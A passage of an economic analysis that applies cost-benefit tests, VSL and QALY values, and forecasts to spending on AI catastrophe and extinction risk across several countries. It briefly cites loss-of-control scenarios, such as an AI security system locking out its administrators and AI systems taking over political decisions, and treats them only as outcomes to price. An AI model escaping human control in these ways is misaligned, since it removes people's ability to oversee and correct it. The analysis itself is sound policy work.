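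The margin is narrow because this test puts a low value on a life. Forty-four years at $100,000 each is $4.4 million, barely above the $4.3 million the package needs. At $50,000 per QALY, a life is worth $2.2 million and the benefit falls to $206 billion. The package then fails at all three discount rates, and even with no discounting its benefit would be only about $405 billion.

Shulman and Thornley reject the $50,000 price because American analysts have used it since the mid-1990s without adjusting it for inflation or growth. Updating it gives more than $100,000, and they cite research that supports still higher values. Their objection is fair, but even at $100,000, modest changes in assumptions would reverse the result. The calculation treats every year saved as a year in full health. If the average year counted as 0.9 of a QALY, the benefit would be $371 billion and the package would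 fail the cost-benefit test. It would also fail if only Americans alive today counted, since they would receive about 80% of the years saved, worth roughly $330 billion.

Viscusi objects to using QALYs for this purpose at all. Agencies generally apply the same VSL to people of all ages, whereas QALYs give a young person's death more weight than an old person's. The amount people pay for safety also rises until middle age and then falls, rather than shrinking steadily with their remaining years. He wants agencies to use willingness to pay to value injuries and illnesses as well as deaths.

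A government that used QALYs would have to be much more confident that the package works. If it valued each QALY at $50,000, the package would have to lower the risk by 0.19 percentage points to break even. That is more than the cautious estimate of 0.1 points but less than the 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley think more likely. The AI research would have to lower the risk by about 0.005 points, or 1 chance in 20,000.

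### People not yet born, and what citizens would pay on principle

The $646 billion includes the lives of children born before the catastrophe, but not those of later generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

Cost-benefit analysis can still count future generations if people alive today care about them. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge designed to help civilisation recover from a disaster. They argue that governments should fund such goods when citizens are willing to pay for them, and that longtermists are free to try to persuade citizens to pay more. If the average American would pay $10 a year for humanity's long-term survival, beyond what they would pay for their own safety, the total would be $3.4 billion a year.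 Over ten years, that would be more than three times the proposed AI budget.

The same reasoning allows a domestic-only analysis to count some foreign deaths. Viscusi thinks US agencies should make benefits to the United States their primary measure. But he argues that if Americans care about the well-being of people abroad, an analysis should count that altruism as a benefit to Americans. He would also count any benefit Americans get when other countries respond to US action with helpful policies of their own.

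Even weak altruism toward foreigners could matter, because there are about 23 of them for every American. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points prevents about 790,000 expected deaths abroad. If Americans as a group would pay $100,000 to prevent each of those deaths, which is 1% of a $10 million VSL, the policy would be worth another $79 billion on top of its domestic benefit of $340 billion.

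Economists can't estimate these amounts from wage data, as they do the VSL, because no job pays extra for endangering foreigners or future generations. An agency would probably have to use surveys, which Viscusi distrusts even for measuring what people would pay for their own safety. Respondents can say that humanity's survival is worth $1,000 a year to them without having to pay it. An analyst would also have to make sure that respondents left out the value of their own lives, which the VSL already counts.

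## Catastrophes that kill only part of the population

Extinction would kill every American however it came about, so an analysis that counts only American deaths can set the fraction killed to 1. For a partial catastrophe, which would kill many people but leave a large part of humanity alive, the analyst has to estimate how many people would die and how many of them would be American.

The table shows how much this matters for a $10 billion measure, the size of the AI budget that Shulman and Thornley propose. The simple version uses 340 million Americans, a $10 million VSL and no discounting. The cautious version uses 330 million Americans, a $7 million VSL and ten years of discounting at 7%, as in their main calculation.

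| Share of Americans who die | American deaths | Break-even risk reduction, simple (percentage points) | Break-even risk reduction, cautious (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 340 million | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 34 million | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 3.4 million | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.3% | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.28 |

A 1-in-340,000 chance of preventing extinction would justify the same cost as about a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that kills 0.3% of Americans, which is close to the toll of COVID-19.

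### Whether smaller disasters are likely enough to make up for it

People usually think smaller disasters are more likely. If a disaster that kills a tenth of the population is ten times as likely as extinction, removing 1% of either risk saves the same number of lives on average. If it is more than ten times as likely, removing 1% of the smaller disaster's risk saves more lives on average.

The 2022 forecasting tournament included questions on both. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives these median probabilities for AI.

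| Forecast | More than a tenth of humanity dies | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 24 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 4.5 |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 4 |

The same post, using a 3% annual discount rate, estimates the value to the United States of removing 1% of the risk the superforecasters predict. For risk by 2050, that is about $8.4 billion for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity and $3.4 billion for extinction. For risk by 2100, it is $5.9 billion for the smaller disasters and $10.5 billion for extinction. The post's author warns that they haven't checked the calculations, but these four figures do follow from the forecasts and assumptions.

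The order reverses because the ratio falls from 24, which is above ten, to 5.6, which is below it. The superforecasters think extinction is very unlikely before 2050 and expect most of the century's danger to come later. The AI experts' ratio is already below ten in 2050. Using their forecasts, removing 1% of the risk by 2050 would be worth roughly $58 billion for the smaller disasters and $125 billion for extinction.

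The fall from $8.4 billion to $5.9 billion is odd, because removing 1% of the risk through 2100 includes removing 1% of the risk through 2050. It happens because the post assumes that all deaths come at the end of each period, so a disaster in 2045 is discounted over 28 years in one column and 78 in the other. Discounting disasters before 2050 from 2050, and later ones from 2100, gives about $12 billion for the smaller disasters and $13 billion for extinction, which almost eliminates the reversal.

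The post also assumes that exactly a tenth of people die, although the forecasts cover anything worse than that, including extinction. It therefore calls its values lower bounds. The superforecasters put the risk by 2050 at 0.73%, of which about 0.03 percentage points are extinction. Counting everyone as killed in an extinction and a tenth of people in the other disasters raises the value of a 1% cut from $8.4 billion to about $11.5 billion. If the other disasters killed 30% of people on average, the value would be about $28 billion.

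To justify its cost, the $10 billion measure has to remove about 3% of the superforecasters' risk by 2050 if only extinction counts, but less than 1% if smaller disasters count too. The lower figure assumes that the measure works against both. Research on controlling a hostile AI system might do that, but a stockpile of masks would help only against some pandemics.

### Forecasts that mix deaths with dollars

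Forecasters give higher probabilities to still smaller disasters, but these forecasts are harder to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. At a $10 million VSL, preventing 50 deaths is worth $500 million, so the damage threshold is 200 times higher than the death threshold. An analyst can't put 62% into the benefit formula without knowing which threshold the forecasters had in mind.

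*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It is the study of 272 experts behind the 10% figure that NDTV reported. It defines a catastrophe as a disaster that causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to things like democracy. At the American value of a life, 1 million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

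But the study does include forecasts both with and without extra safeguards, which is rare. The experts gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from "competitive dynamics", meaning companies or states racing to release AI systems. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, a reduction of at least 6.6 percentage points.

The value of that reduction to Americans depends on which threshold the disaster crosses. If the disaster costs the world $100 billion and the United States bears a quarter, roughly its share of world output, the reduction is worth less than $2 billion. If it kills 1 million people spread evenly across the world's population, about 41,000 of them are American, and the reduction is worth about $27 billion. A $10 billion measure that achieved the reduction would be worth its cost only in the second case.

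### Where the harm falls

In a domestic-only analysis, preventing one disaster can be worth far more than preventing another with the same global death toll. Suppose a disaster kills 82 million people, 1% of humanity. Using the simple inputs, the table compares deaths spread evenly across the world with a disaster centred on the United States, where half the victims are American, and one mostly abroad, where one victim in a thousand is American.

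| Where people die | American deaths | US death fraction | Value of those deaths | Break-even risk reduction for $10 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly around the world | 3.4 million | 1% | $34 trillion | 0.03 |
| Half in the United States | 41 million | 12% | $410 trillion | 0.002 |
| Almost all abroad | 82,000 | 0.02% | $820 billion | 1.2 |

The required reduction is 500 times larger in the last row than in the second. An engineered virus might come close to the even case, although countries with better hospitals and earlier vaccines would lose fewer people. An attack that shut down American power and water for months would be closer to the second. A regional war that AI systems helped to start could be closer to the third.

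Published scenarios are a poor guide to where an AI disaster is most likely to strike. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the United States as the default setting because most of the literature does, and that choice may have little to do with the actual risk there.

When nearly all the victims are foreign, the domestic case depends on other losses. American companies would lose suppliers and customers. If that cut GDP by 3% for two years, it would cost about $1.9 trillion, more than twice the value of the 82,000 American deaths. A 10% chance that the disaster later spread to the United States and killed 1% of Americans would add 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion. Including both losses lowers the break-even risk reduction from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.16.

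These numbers are invented, but they show how a government could care a lot about a foreign disaster without counting any foreign deaths. They leave out security losses, which are even harder to price. A collapse abroad could draw American troops into a war or leave nuclear weapons without a government to guard them. An analyst who counts such losses has to argue for each one separately, but can calculate the loss from extinction using only the population and the VSL.

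### What COVID-19 cost

COVID-19, Jones's benchmark for spending on AI risk, also shows how much a count of deaths leaves out. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimates the total cost to the United States, and its appendix breaks that cost into four parts.

| Loss | How they estimated it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Fall in forecast GDP through 2030 | $7.6 trillion |
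| Deaths | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | About 1 million survivors, each losing 35% of the value of a life | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults, each losing $20,000 | $1.6 trillion |

Deaths make up only 27% of the total. The estimate dates from the first year of the pandemic, and some of the forecasts it relies on were wrong. Confirmed American deaths have since passed 1.2 million. At the same VSL, that would raise the cost of deaths to $8.4 trillion and the total to about $20 trillion, if nothing else changed.

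Shulman and Thornley use the $16 trillion to defend the pandemic part of their package. Reducing the annual chance of such a loss by 0.2 percentage points is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%, so the measures would have to cut that risk by a fifth. These measures cost about $30 billion a year, slightly less than the $32 billion benefit.

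The measures would not be justified if only deaths counted. Even with 1.2 million deaths, a 0.2-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth only about $17 billion a year. Whether the measures are justified in this case therefore depends on the losses that the VSL formula leaves out.

This argument is much less speculative than the rest of the chapter because pandemics of this size have happened, so it doesn't require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event. AI has not yet caused a disaster on this scale, so an analyst can use the $16 trillion figure as the possible cost of one but can't assume that it would happen once a century.

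In the COVID-19 estimate, the total cost is almost four times the value of the deaths alone, but that ratio also can't be applied to every death toll. Martin and Pindyck note that the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP or on what survivors consumed. The ratio should also shrink as disasters get bigger. If a tenth of Americans died, the deaths alone would be valued at $340 trillion, or about 11 years of GDP, and even a severe depression would add little to that.

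### Economic collapse without mass death

If an AI system wrecked the economy without killing anyone, the loss would be zero under the benefit formula. A full cost-benefit analysis would still count it, since lost income is already measured in dollars.

Stix and colleagues tried to estimate how large such losses could be. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 had enough detail to price. In one, a security system locks out its own administrators, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure across the United States slow drastically. They estimated the damage by scaling up the losses from two hurricanes to the whole country. The result is $1.28 trillion based on Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, and $25.4 trillion based on Maria, which did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's GDP in 2017.

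In another scenario, AI systems cause blackouts in the United States and Europe. If 5% to 15% of electricity demand went unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss would average $2.26 trillion, about $1.3 trillion of it in the United States. A third scenario is a global slump as deep as the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15%. A slump that deep would cost $16.7 trillion today, including about $4.4 trillion in the United States if US output fell by the same proportion.

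GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* looks at a smaller event, an attack that does $100 billion of damage. To do that much damage, the attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. GovAI thinks the main obstacle would be coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and that a $10 billion attack would be considerably easier.

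| Disaster prevented | US loss | Break-even risk reduction for $10 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid attack | $100 billion | 10 |
| Three months of partial blackouts | $1.3 trillion | 0.8 |
| Slump the size of the Great Depression | $4.4 trillion | 0.2 |
| Nationwide infrastructure gridlock | $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion | 0.8 to 0.04 |

The blackout estimate may be too high. If 100 million Americans use an average amount of electricity, GovAI's scenario implies a loss of about $4,600 per megawatt-hour, less than half the lowest price that Stix and colleagues use. Stix and colleagues also don't estimate how likely any of their scenarios is. Insurers could help estimate the size of the losses. AI Frontiers, an online publication, describes an exercise in which insurers estimate the damage from a plane attack on data centres in Virginia combined with a cyberattack on a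 large cloud provider.

Even for the largest loss in the table, measures would have to reduce the risk by more than a hundred times as much as for extinction to be justified. But a government could prevent several smaller disasters over the life of one programme, and it would have a better chance of learning from the first.

A permanent loss is much worse than a slump that ends. Solving Martin and Pindyck's formula for the share of people killed shows how many deaths would be as bad as a lasting fall in everyone's consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, the answer is:

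> equivalent death fraction = (1 ÷ (1 − fall in consumption) − 1) ÷ 7

Making a population permanently 10% poorer is as bad as the death of 1.6% of its people, and making it permanently 50% poorer is as bad as the death of 14%. With a risk aversion of 4, the 14% rises to 33%, because people mind large losses more. So if AI could leave Americans permanently 10% poorer, a $10 billion measure would break even by lowering that risk by about 0.02 percentage points.

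### Losing political control and staying alive

A permanent loss of political control is harder to value because no market prices it. AI might help a small group seize power permanently, or AI systems might take over the decisions that voters and governments now make. People could stay alive and even grow richer, so the formula would again give zero.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The United States is one of the eight, but the forecast isn't about any particular two. Saeri and colleagues suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to a disaster that kills more than 100 million people than to one that kills 1 million. Stix and colleagues left permanent human disempowerment out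 of their estimates because it is so uncertain.

One way to include permanent rule by an AI system is to ask what chance of death people would accept to avoid it. If they would accept a 1-in-10 chance, the outcome can be counted as equivalent to a disaster that kills a tenth of Americans. A $10 billion measure would then have to lower its probability by 0.003 percentage points to justify the cost. The accepted chance of death would have to come from surveys, and few people have a settled view on the question.

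Loss of power without deaths could still affect how an analyst uses the AI researchers' 10% estimate. If it makes up half of that estimate, the chance of a catastrophe that kills people is 5%. An analyst who treats losing power as equivalent to a 1-in-10 chance of death would use 5.5%, and one who thinks living without that power would be as bad as dying would use the full 10%.

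## Smaller and poorer countries

A dollar of AI safety research lowers the world's risk by about the same amount whoever pays for it. In a domestic-only analysis, though, the United States counts the benefit to 340 million people, while New Zealand counts the benefit to about 5 million. Most other governments would also be limited to counting benefits to their own people, because national cost-benefit analyses have historically focused on domestic effects, as Bressler and Heal (2022) explain in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*.

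What a country gains from each dollar depends on four things:

> benefit per dollar = risk reduction per dollar × death fraction × population × VSL

For extinction, the first two are roughly the same everywhere, but population × VSL varies enormously between countries. If VSL rises in proportion to income, a country's benefit per dollar is proportional to the size of its economy, because population times income per person is national income. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so it would get about a quarter of the world's benefit from any safety measure, while Britain would get about 3%.

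Under the same assumption, the break-even formula depends on cost as a share of GDP:

> break-even risk reduction = (cost ÷ GDP) ÷ (death fraction × VSL as a multiple of GDP per person)

A value of statistical life of $8.5 million was about 110 times American GDP per person in 2022. If that multiple held everywhere, a measure costing 0.1% of GDP would break even in a country of any size if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.0009 percentage points. But a $1 billion measure costs 0.003% of GDP in the United States and about 0.4% in New Zealand, so it would have to reduce the risk by more than a hundred times as much to break even for New Zealand.

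### Whether VSLs rise in proportion to income

Economists measure this relationship with the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means the two rise in proportion. The largest collection of evidence comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 VSL estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries.

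On average, these estimates support proportionality. In the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the simplest model gives an elasticity of 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. The estimate is 1.02 after allowing for differences in study methods, and 1.14 when comparing countries within the same year. Little can be learned from changes over time within individual countries, because few countries have enough studies from different years.

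The average may hide a difference between rich and poor countries. The OECD found elasticities between 1.16 and 2.14 in low- and middle-income countries, and between −0.6 and 1.5 in high-income countries. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. They estimated elasticities of about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. Both sets of results suggest that the VSL responds more strongly to income in poorer countries. The OECD's range implies that it falls faster than income there, while Masterman and Viscusi's estimate implies that it falls roughly in proportion to income.

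The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends an elasticity of 1, with tests at 0.5 for high-income countries and 1.5 for the rest. The table shows the benefit per dollar in three countries, as a share of the American benefit, under each of the three elasticities.

| Country | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16% | 13% | 10% |
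| India | 76% | 13% | 2% |
| New Zealand | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The choice of elasticity barely matters for Britain or New Zealand, whose incomes are not that far below America's. India has more than four times as many people as the United States but only about a thirtieth of the income per person, so the elasticity determines whether it gains nearly as much as the United States or almost nothing. An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to believe for India because the evidence for it comes from rich countries.

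These comparisons use market exchange rates because a safety programme buys chips and hires researchers on world markets, where India's lower domestic prices don't help. Adjusting for those prices would make India's economy more than half the size of the American one, instead of about a seventh. Bressler and Heal similarly argue that in cost-benefit analysis between countries, the test of whether winners could compensate losers works only in money that people can exchange.

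### The British case

Governments don't have to use the VSL that research suggests. British GDP per person is close to the OECD average, so the OECD's method would give Britain a VSL of about $7 million. British officials use roughly £2 million, or $2.7 million.

Toby Ord, in a forum exchange with Thornley, raised the case of Britain, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States. He thought Britain's official value of a life was also about a fifth of the American one. Britain would therefore get 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 of the benefit, and Ord concluded that the $400 billion package would fail a British test by a factor of about 25.

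That would be right if the package only just broke even in the United States, but its American benefit is $646 billion. Dividing by 25 gives a British benefit of about $26 billion, so the cost exceeds the benefit by a factor of about 15. With Shulman and Thornley's most favourable American figure, $8.05 trillion, the British benefit is $322 billion and the ratio of benefit to cost is about 0.8.

Ord's second ratio of one fifth also fits only one of those figures. The £2 million (about $2.7 million) is about a fifth of the $11.8 million used in the favourable calculation, but nearly two-fifths of the $7 million used in the main one. The table redoes the British calculation directly, using a population of 69 million and a VSL of $2.7 million.

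| Risk reduction and discount rate | British benefit | Benefit-cost ratio at $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, 7% | $52 billion | 0.13 |
| 0.1 points, 3% | $76 billion | 0.19 |
| 0.5 points, 3% | $381 billion | 0.95 |
| 0.5 points, 1.5% | $441 billion | 1.1 |

The last row uses the lower discount rate that British guidance has long applied to risks to life. So Britain could justify paying for the whole package alone, but only if the package works five times as well as the main calculation assumes. With the cautious risk reduction, the package falls far short of justifying its cost to Britain at any of these discount rates.

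Thornley replied that the chapter's cautious inputs help its conclusion apply to other countries, although some measures would still be too expensive for some of them. For example, at the 7% rate, the package's $10 billion of AI spending would be worth it for Britain if it lowered the risk of global catastrophe by about 0.019 percentage points. That is about one-fiftieth of the 1% risk per average decade implied by Ord's estimate for AI. A British official could find a reduction of that size plausible and still reject the full $400 billion package.

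The best British budget would still be smaller than the American one, because the last dollar spent has to pass the test, not just the average dollar. Suppose again that the first $1 billion of AI research lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and each further billion lowers it by half as much as the one before. With the cautious inputs, the United States should spend $4 billion. Britain would need each billion to lower the risk by about 0.00106 percentage points, so even the first billion falls just short. A British programme of a few hundred million dollars might pass if it funded only the best projects.

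### A $1 billion measure in six countries

Official values of a life differ for reasons that have little to do with income. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis recommended A$5.7 million in 2024 dollars, or roughly US$4 million. New Zealand's transport agency adopted NZ$12.5 million in 2023, or about US$7 million, although New Zealanders are poorer than Australians.

India has no single official figure in general use. Its GDP per person is about two-fifths of the average for low- and middle-income countries, so the table scales the OECD's $1 million for that group down to $0.4 million. For the Netherlands, it uses the OECD's $8.4 million for the European Union. The table covers the risk of imminent extinction and applies no discounting.

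| Country | Residents | Value of a life | Cost per resident | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $14.2 million | $3 | 0.00002 |
| India | 1.46 billion | $0.4 million | $0.70 | 0.00017 |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $2.7 million | $14 | 0.00054 |
| Netherlands | 18 million | $8.4 million | $56 | 0.00066 |
| Australia | 28 million | $4 million | $36 | 0.0009 |
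| New Zealand | 5.3 million | $7 million | $190 | 0.0027 |

India comes second despite its poverty because it has so many people. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, which would cut its VSL to about $0.25 million, India would need a smaller reduction than Britain. Britain has almost four times as many people as the Netherlands but needs only a slightly smaller reduction, because it uses such a low value for a life. If Britain used $7 million instead, its break-even reduction would fall to about 0.0002 points.

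All of these reductions look tiny. New Zealand's is about one part in 370 of a 1% risk. Whether a measure would achieve it depends on how much safety $1 billion buys, and the available guesses divide the countries:

- Under Jones's baseline, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.000012 points, which is too little for any of the six.
- At the average rate that Shulman and Thornley assume for their package, it buys 0.00025 points. The United States and India pass, and the other four fail.
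- If $1 billion removes a thousandth of a 1% risk, or 0.001 points, every country except New Zealand passes, though Australia only just does.

For the United States, the average rate in the package is about 12 times the rate needed to justify the spending. An American official could therefore overestimate the rate by a factor of ten and still be right to spend the money, but a British official who made the same mistake would waste most of it.

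### Jones's model in a smaller economy

Jones calibrates his model to the United States, but his rule for spending nothing also works for a smaller economy acting alone. In his equations, the risk depends on the total amount spent. If a country has a quarter as many people with the same incomes, giving up 1% of income raises a quarter as much money and removes about a quarter as much risk. If it has the same number of people with a quarter of the income, they also raise a quarter as much. As long as people value their lives at the same multiple of income, the rule becomes:

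> spend nothing if 4.2 × (size of economy ÷ size of US economy) < 1

The 4.2 is the American baseline value without Jones's rounding. Spending therefore falls to zero once an economy is smaller than about 24% of the American one. With his rounded value of 3, the limit is a third. China is the only other country above either limit. Germany, Japan, India and Britain have economies between about an eighth and a sixth the size of America's, so the model's recommended spending is zero for each of them, compared with 15.8% of GDP for the United States.

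However, the 4.2 comes from equations that set ten years of spending against one year's cost. With the years matched, it falls to 0.42, and at a 1% risk the United States should spend nothing either. At higher risks, smaller economies can justify acting alone. The table shows the smallest extinction risk at which the first dollar pays for itself, with the years matched and Jones's other inputs unchanged.

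| Economy | Size relative to the United States | Smallest risk that justifies spending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 2.4% |
| China | 63% | 4% |
| Germany | 16% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 18% |
| Australia | 6% | 40% |
| New Zealand | 0.9% | impossible |

The median AI researcher's risk estimate of 10% would be enough to justify the spending in the United States and China, but not in any other country in the table. In New Zealand, the risk would have to be above 100%. If each dollar were ten times as effective, the minimum risk for every country would be about a tenth as high. Britain could then justify spending at a risk of 1.8% and Australia at 4%, while New Zealand would still need a risk of more than 25%.

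### Sharing the cost

Thornley also answered Ord that countries could share the cost of measures that none of them could justify alone. A coalition can add up its members' benefits, while the cost of discovering how to control an AI system stays the same however many countries join.

In Jones's model with the years matched, joint spending changes the answer even at a 1% risk. The world economy is about 3.8 times the American one, which raises the product from 0.42 to 1.6. Every government that counted only its own citizens would spend nothing, yet all of them would gain by spending together. The United States, China and the European Union add up to about 2.3 American economies, just short of the 2.4 needed, so one more large member would be enough.

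Shulman and Thornley's hypothetical $1 trillion measure also becomes worthwhile when countries share its cost. It lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $646 billion to Americans on the cautious inputs. For the European Union's roughly 450 million people, it is worth about $1.07 trillion, using the OECD's $8.4 million VSL and the same discounting. If the two split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States pays about $380 billion and the EU about $620 billion, and each receives benefits worth 1.7 times what it pays. The measure would be only just worthwhile for the EU alone, and it would not be worthwhile if EU members used VSLs as low as Britain's.

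Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when all parties would benefit. The larger argument of Shulman and Thornley's chapter is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, together with what citizens would pay on principle, justifies most of what longtermists want governments to do. Ord thought this argument would be weaker if the calculation worked only after a difficult treaty negotiation.

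Thornley agreed that treaties are difficult but pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that it succeeded because American analysts found that the United States would benefit from acting alone, and even more if others joined. A country in that position can start before negotiations finish.

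The comparison works for cheap AI measures. If the United States can justify $10 billion of research by itself, the research does not depend on help from Britain or India. The comparison works less well for the $1 trillion measure, which the United States would not fund alone on the cautious inputs, so the negotiation could fail before anyone had spent anything. Even for the $10 billion of research, Britain would have little reason to contribute if it expected the United States to pay anyway. A British analyst has to estimate how much further Britain's own contribution would reduce the risk.

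A coalition also has to compare the value of lives in different countries. A government that counts only its own people avoids this. India, for example, can weigh Indian lives against Indian money without deciding what an American life is worth. Bressler and Heal describe a 1995 draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that valued a death in a developed country at ten times a death in a developing one. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and it was dropped during the panel's review.

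When countries split costs in proportion to benefits, a low VSL helps poorer countries by lowering their share. If the six countries in the earlier table split $1 billion this way, each American would pay about $2.40 and each Indian about 7 cents. But the same VSLs would hurt Indians if the coalition also used them to decide whom to protect first, for example when distributing a scarce vaccine.

### Countries whose money goes further

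The scaling rule assumes that a dollar does equal good whoever spends it, but some governments can do things that others can't. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. A Dutch or Taiwanese measure might therefore affect AI development worldwide in a way that an equally expensive Australian one could not.

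In the six-country table, the Netherlands needs about 30 times as much risk reduction per dollar as the United States. Suppose it spent $100 million on inspectors who track where the most advanced chipmaking machines go and who uses the chips. The spending would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.000066 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1.5 million. That is plausible if governments needed the inspectors' records to enforce an agreement on AI, but not if they would get the same information from the United States anyway.

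The European Union's rules can influence products sold elsewhere, because a company that has to meet EU safety rules may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to maintain a separate version for Europe. The EU's domestic stake is also large. With the OECD's values, its population × VSL is about $3.8 quadrillion, compared with $2.9 quadrillion for the United States. Its members already have institutions for making joint rules, which makes it easier to form a coalition.

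Countries without chips or large markets can still try to persuade others. Suppose New Zealand spent $10 million on diplomacy that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing an agreement that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction would be 0.0001 percentage points, almost four times the reduction New Zealand needs to break even on the $10 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small country might do better by influencing other governments' spending than by funding research directly.

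### Protection that stays at home

A country can also prepare to survive a disaster it can't prevent. The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied how New Zealand could keep going after a nuclear war or another catastrophe far away. The country grows far more food than its people eat, but its farmers and truck drivers depend on imported fuel. Fuel reserves, local seed production and plans for rationing would mainly help New Zealanders.

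A small population is much less of a disadvantage here, because a smaller country needs less fuel and fewer seeds. Suppose New Zealand spends $500 million on preparations, or about $94 per resident. To break even, the preparations must lower the average resident's chance of dying by about 0.0013 percentage points. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that cuts off trade, and the preparations would then save 1% of the population, the reduction is 0.01 points, more than seven times the break-even amount. At Shulman and Thornley's average rate, spending the same $500 million on global measures would lower the risk by only about 0.0001 points, less than a tenth of the break-even amount.

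This kind of preparation could help if people used AI to start a pandemic and New Zealand closed its borders in time, or if AI systems shut down infrastructure or trade abroad. It would do little against an AI system that was trying to kill everyone and could reach New Zealand as easily as anywhere else.

Preparation that works also weakens the domestic case for prevention. If it would let half of New Zealanders survive a disaster that would otherwise kill them all, preventing that disaster is worth half as much to New Zealand. A $1 billion preventive measure would then have to reduce the risk by 0.0054 percentage points to break even, up from 0.0027.

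## When mitigation means slowing AI

A research grant costs what the government pays for it. A law that delays AI or limits what companies may build costs the Treasury very little, but people lose the benefits the technology would have brought them in the meantime. A cost-benefit analysis has to count those lost benefits as a cost of the law and weigh them against the danger it avoids.

To estimate the cost of a rule that slows AI, an analyst forecasts the economy with and without the rule. The cost includes the value customers would have got from AI services beyond the price they would have paid, the profits companies would have made, and any deaths that better drugs would have prevented. The delay also frees chips, electricity and engineers for other work, which reduces the cost. A sale that moves from one American company to another doesn't add to the cost, because one company gains what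 the other loses.

Suppose a delay costs the United States 1% of GDP once, or about $300 billion ($880 per resident). With 340 million Americans, a $10 million VSL and no discounting, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points ($300 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion), or 1 chance in 11,000. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about population, VSL and discounting, the threshold rises to about 0.026 points. Both figures are small next to most estimates of AI risk, but a delay may cost far more than 1% of GDP.

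### When a delay loses more

If AI would raise growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, a one-year delay leaves the country about 1% poorer in each of those ten years, so the loss is $3 trillion instead of $300 billion. The table extends this to faster growth and to medical advances, again for a one-year delay, using the figure of about 3 million American deaths a year.

| What AI would have provided | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
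|---|---|---|
| A single gain of 1% of GDP | $300 billion | 0.009 |
| One extra point of growth for ten years | $3 trillion | 0.09 |
| Cures that prevent a tenth of deaths | $3 trillion | 0.09 |
| Cures that prevent half of deaths | $15 trillion | 0.44 |
| Growth of 10% instead of 2% for ten years | $38 trillion | 1.1 |

The VSL doesn't affect the two rows about cures, because both the losses and the benefits are counted in lives. If delaying cures leads to 1.5 million deaths, or 0.44% of the population, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by 0.44 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. A higher VSL strengthens the case for restraint only when the losses are in money.

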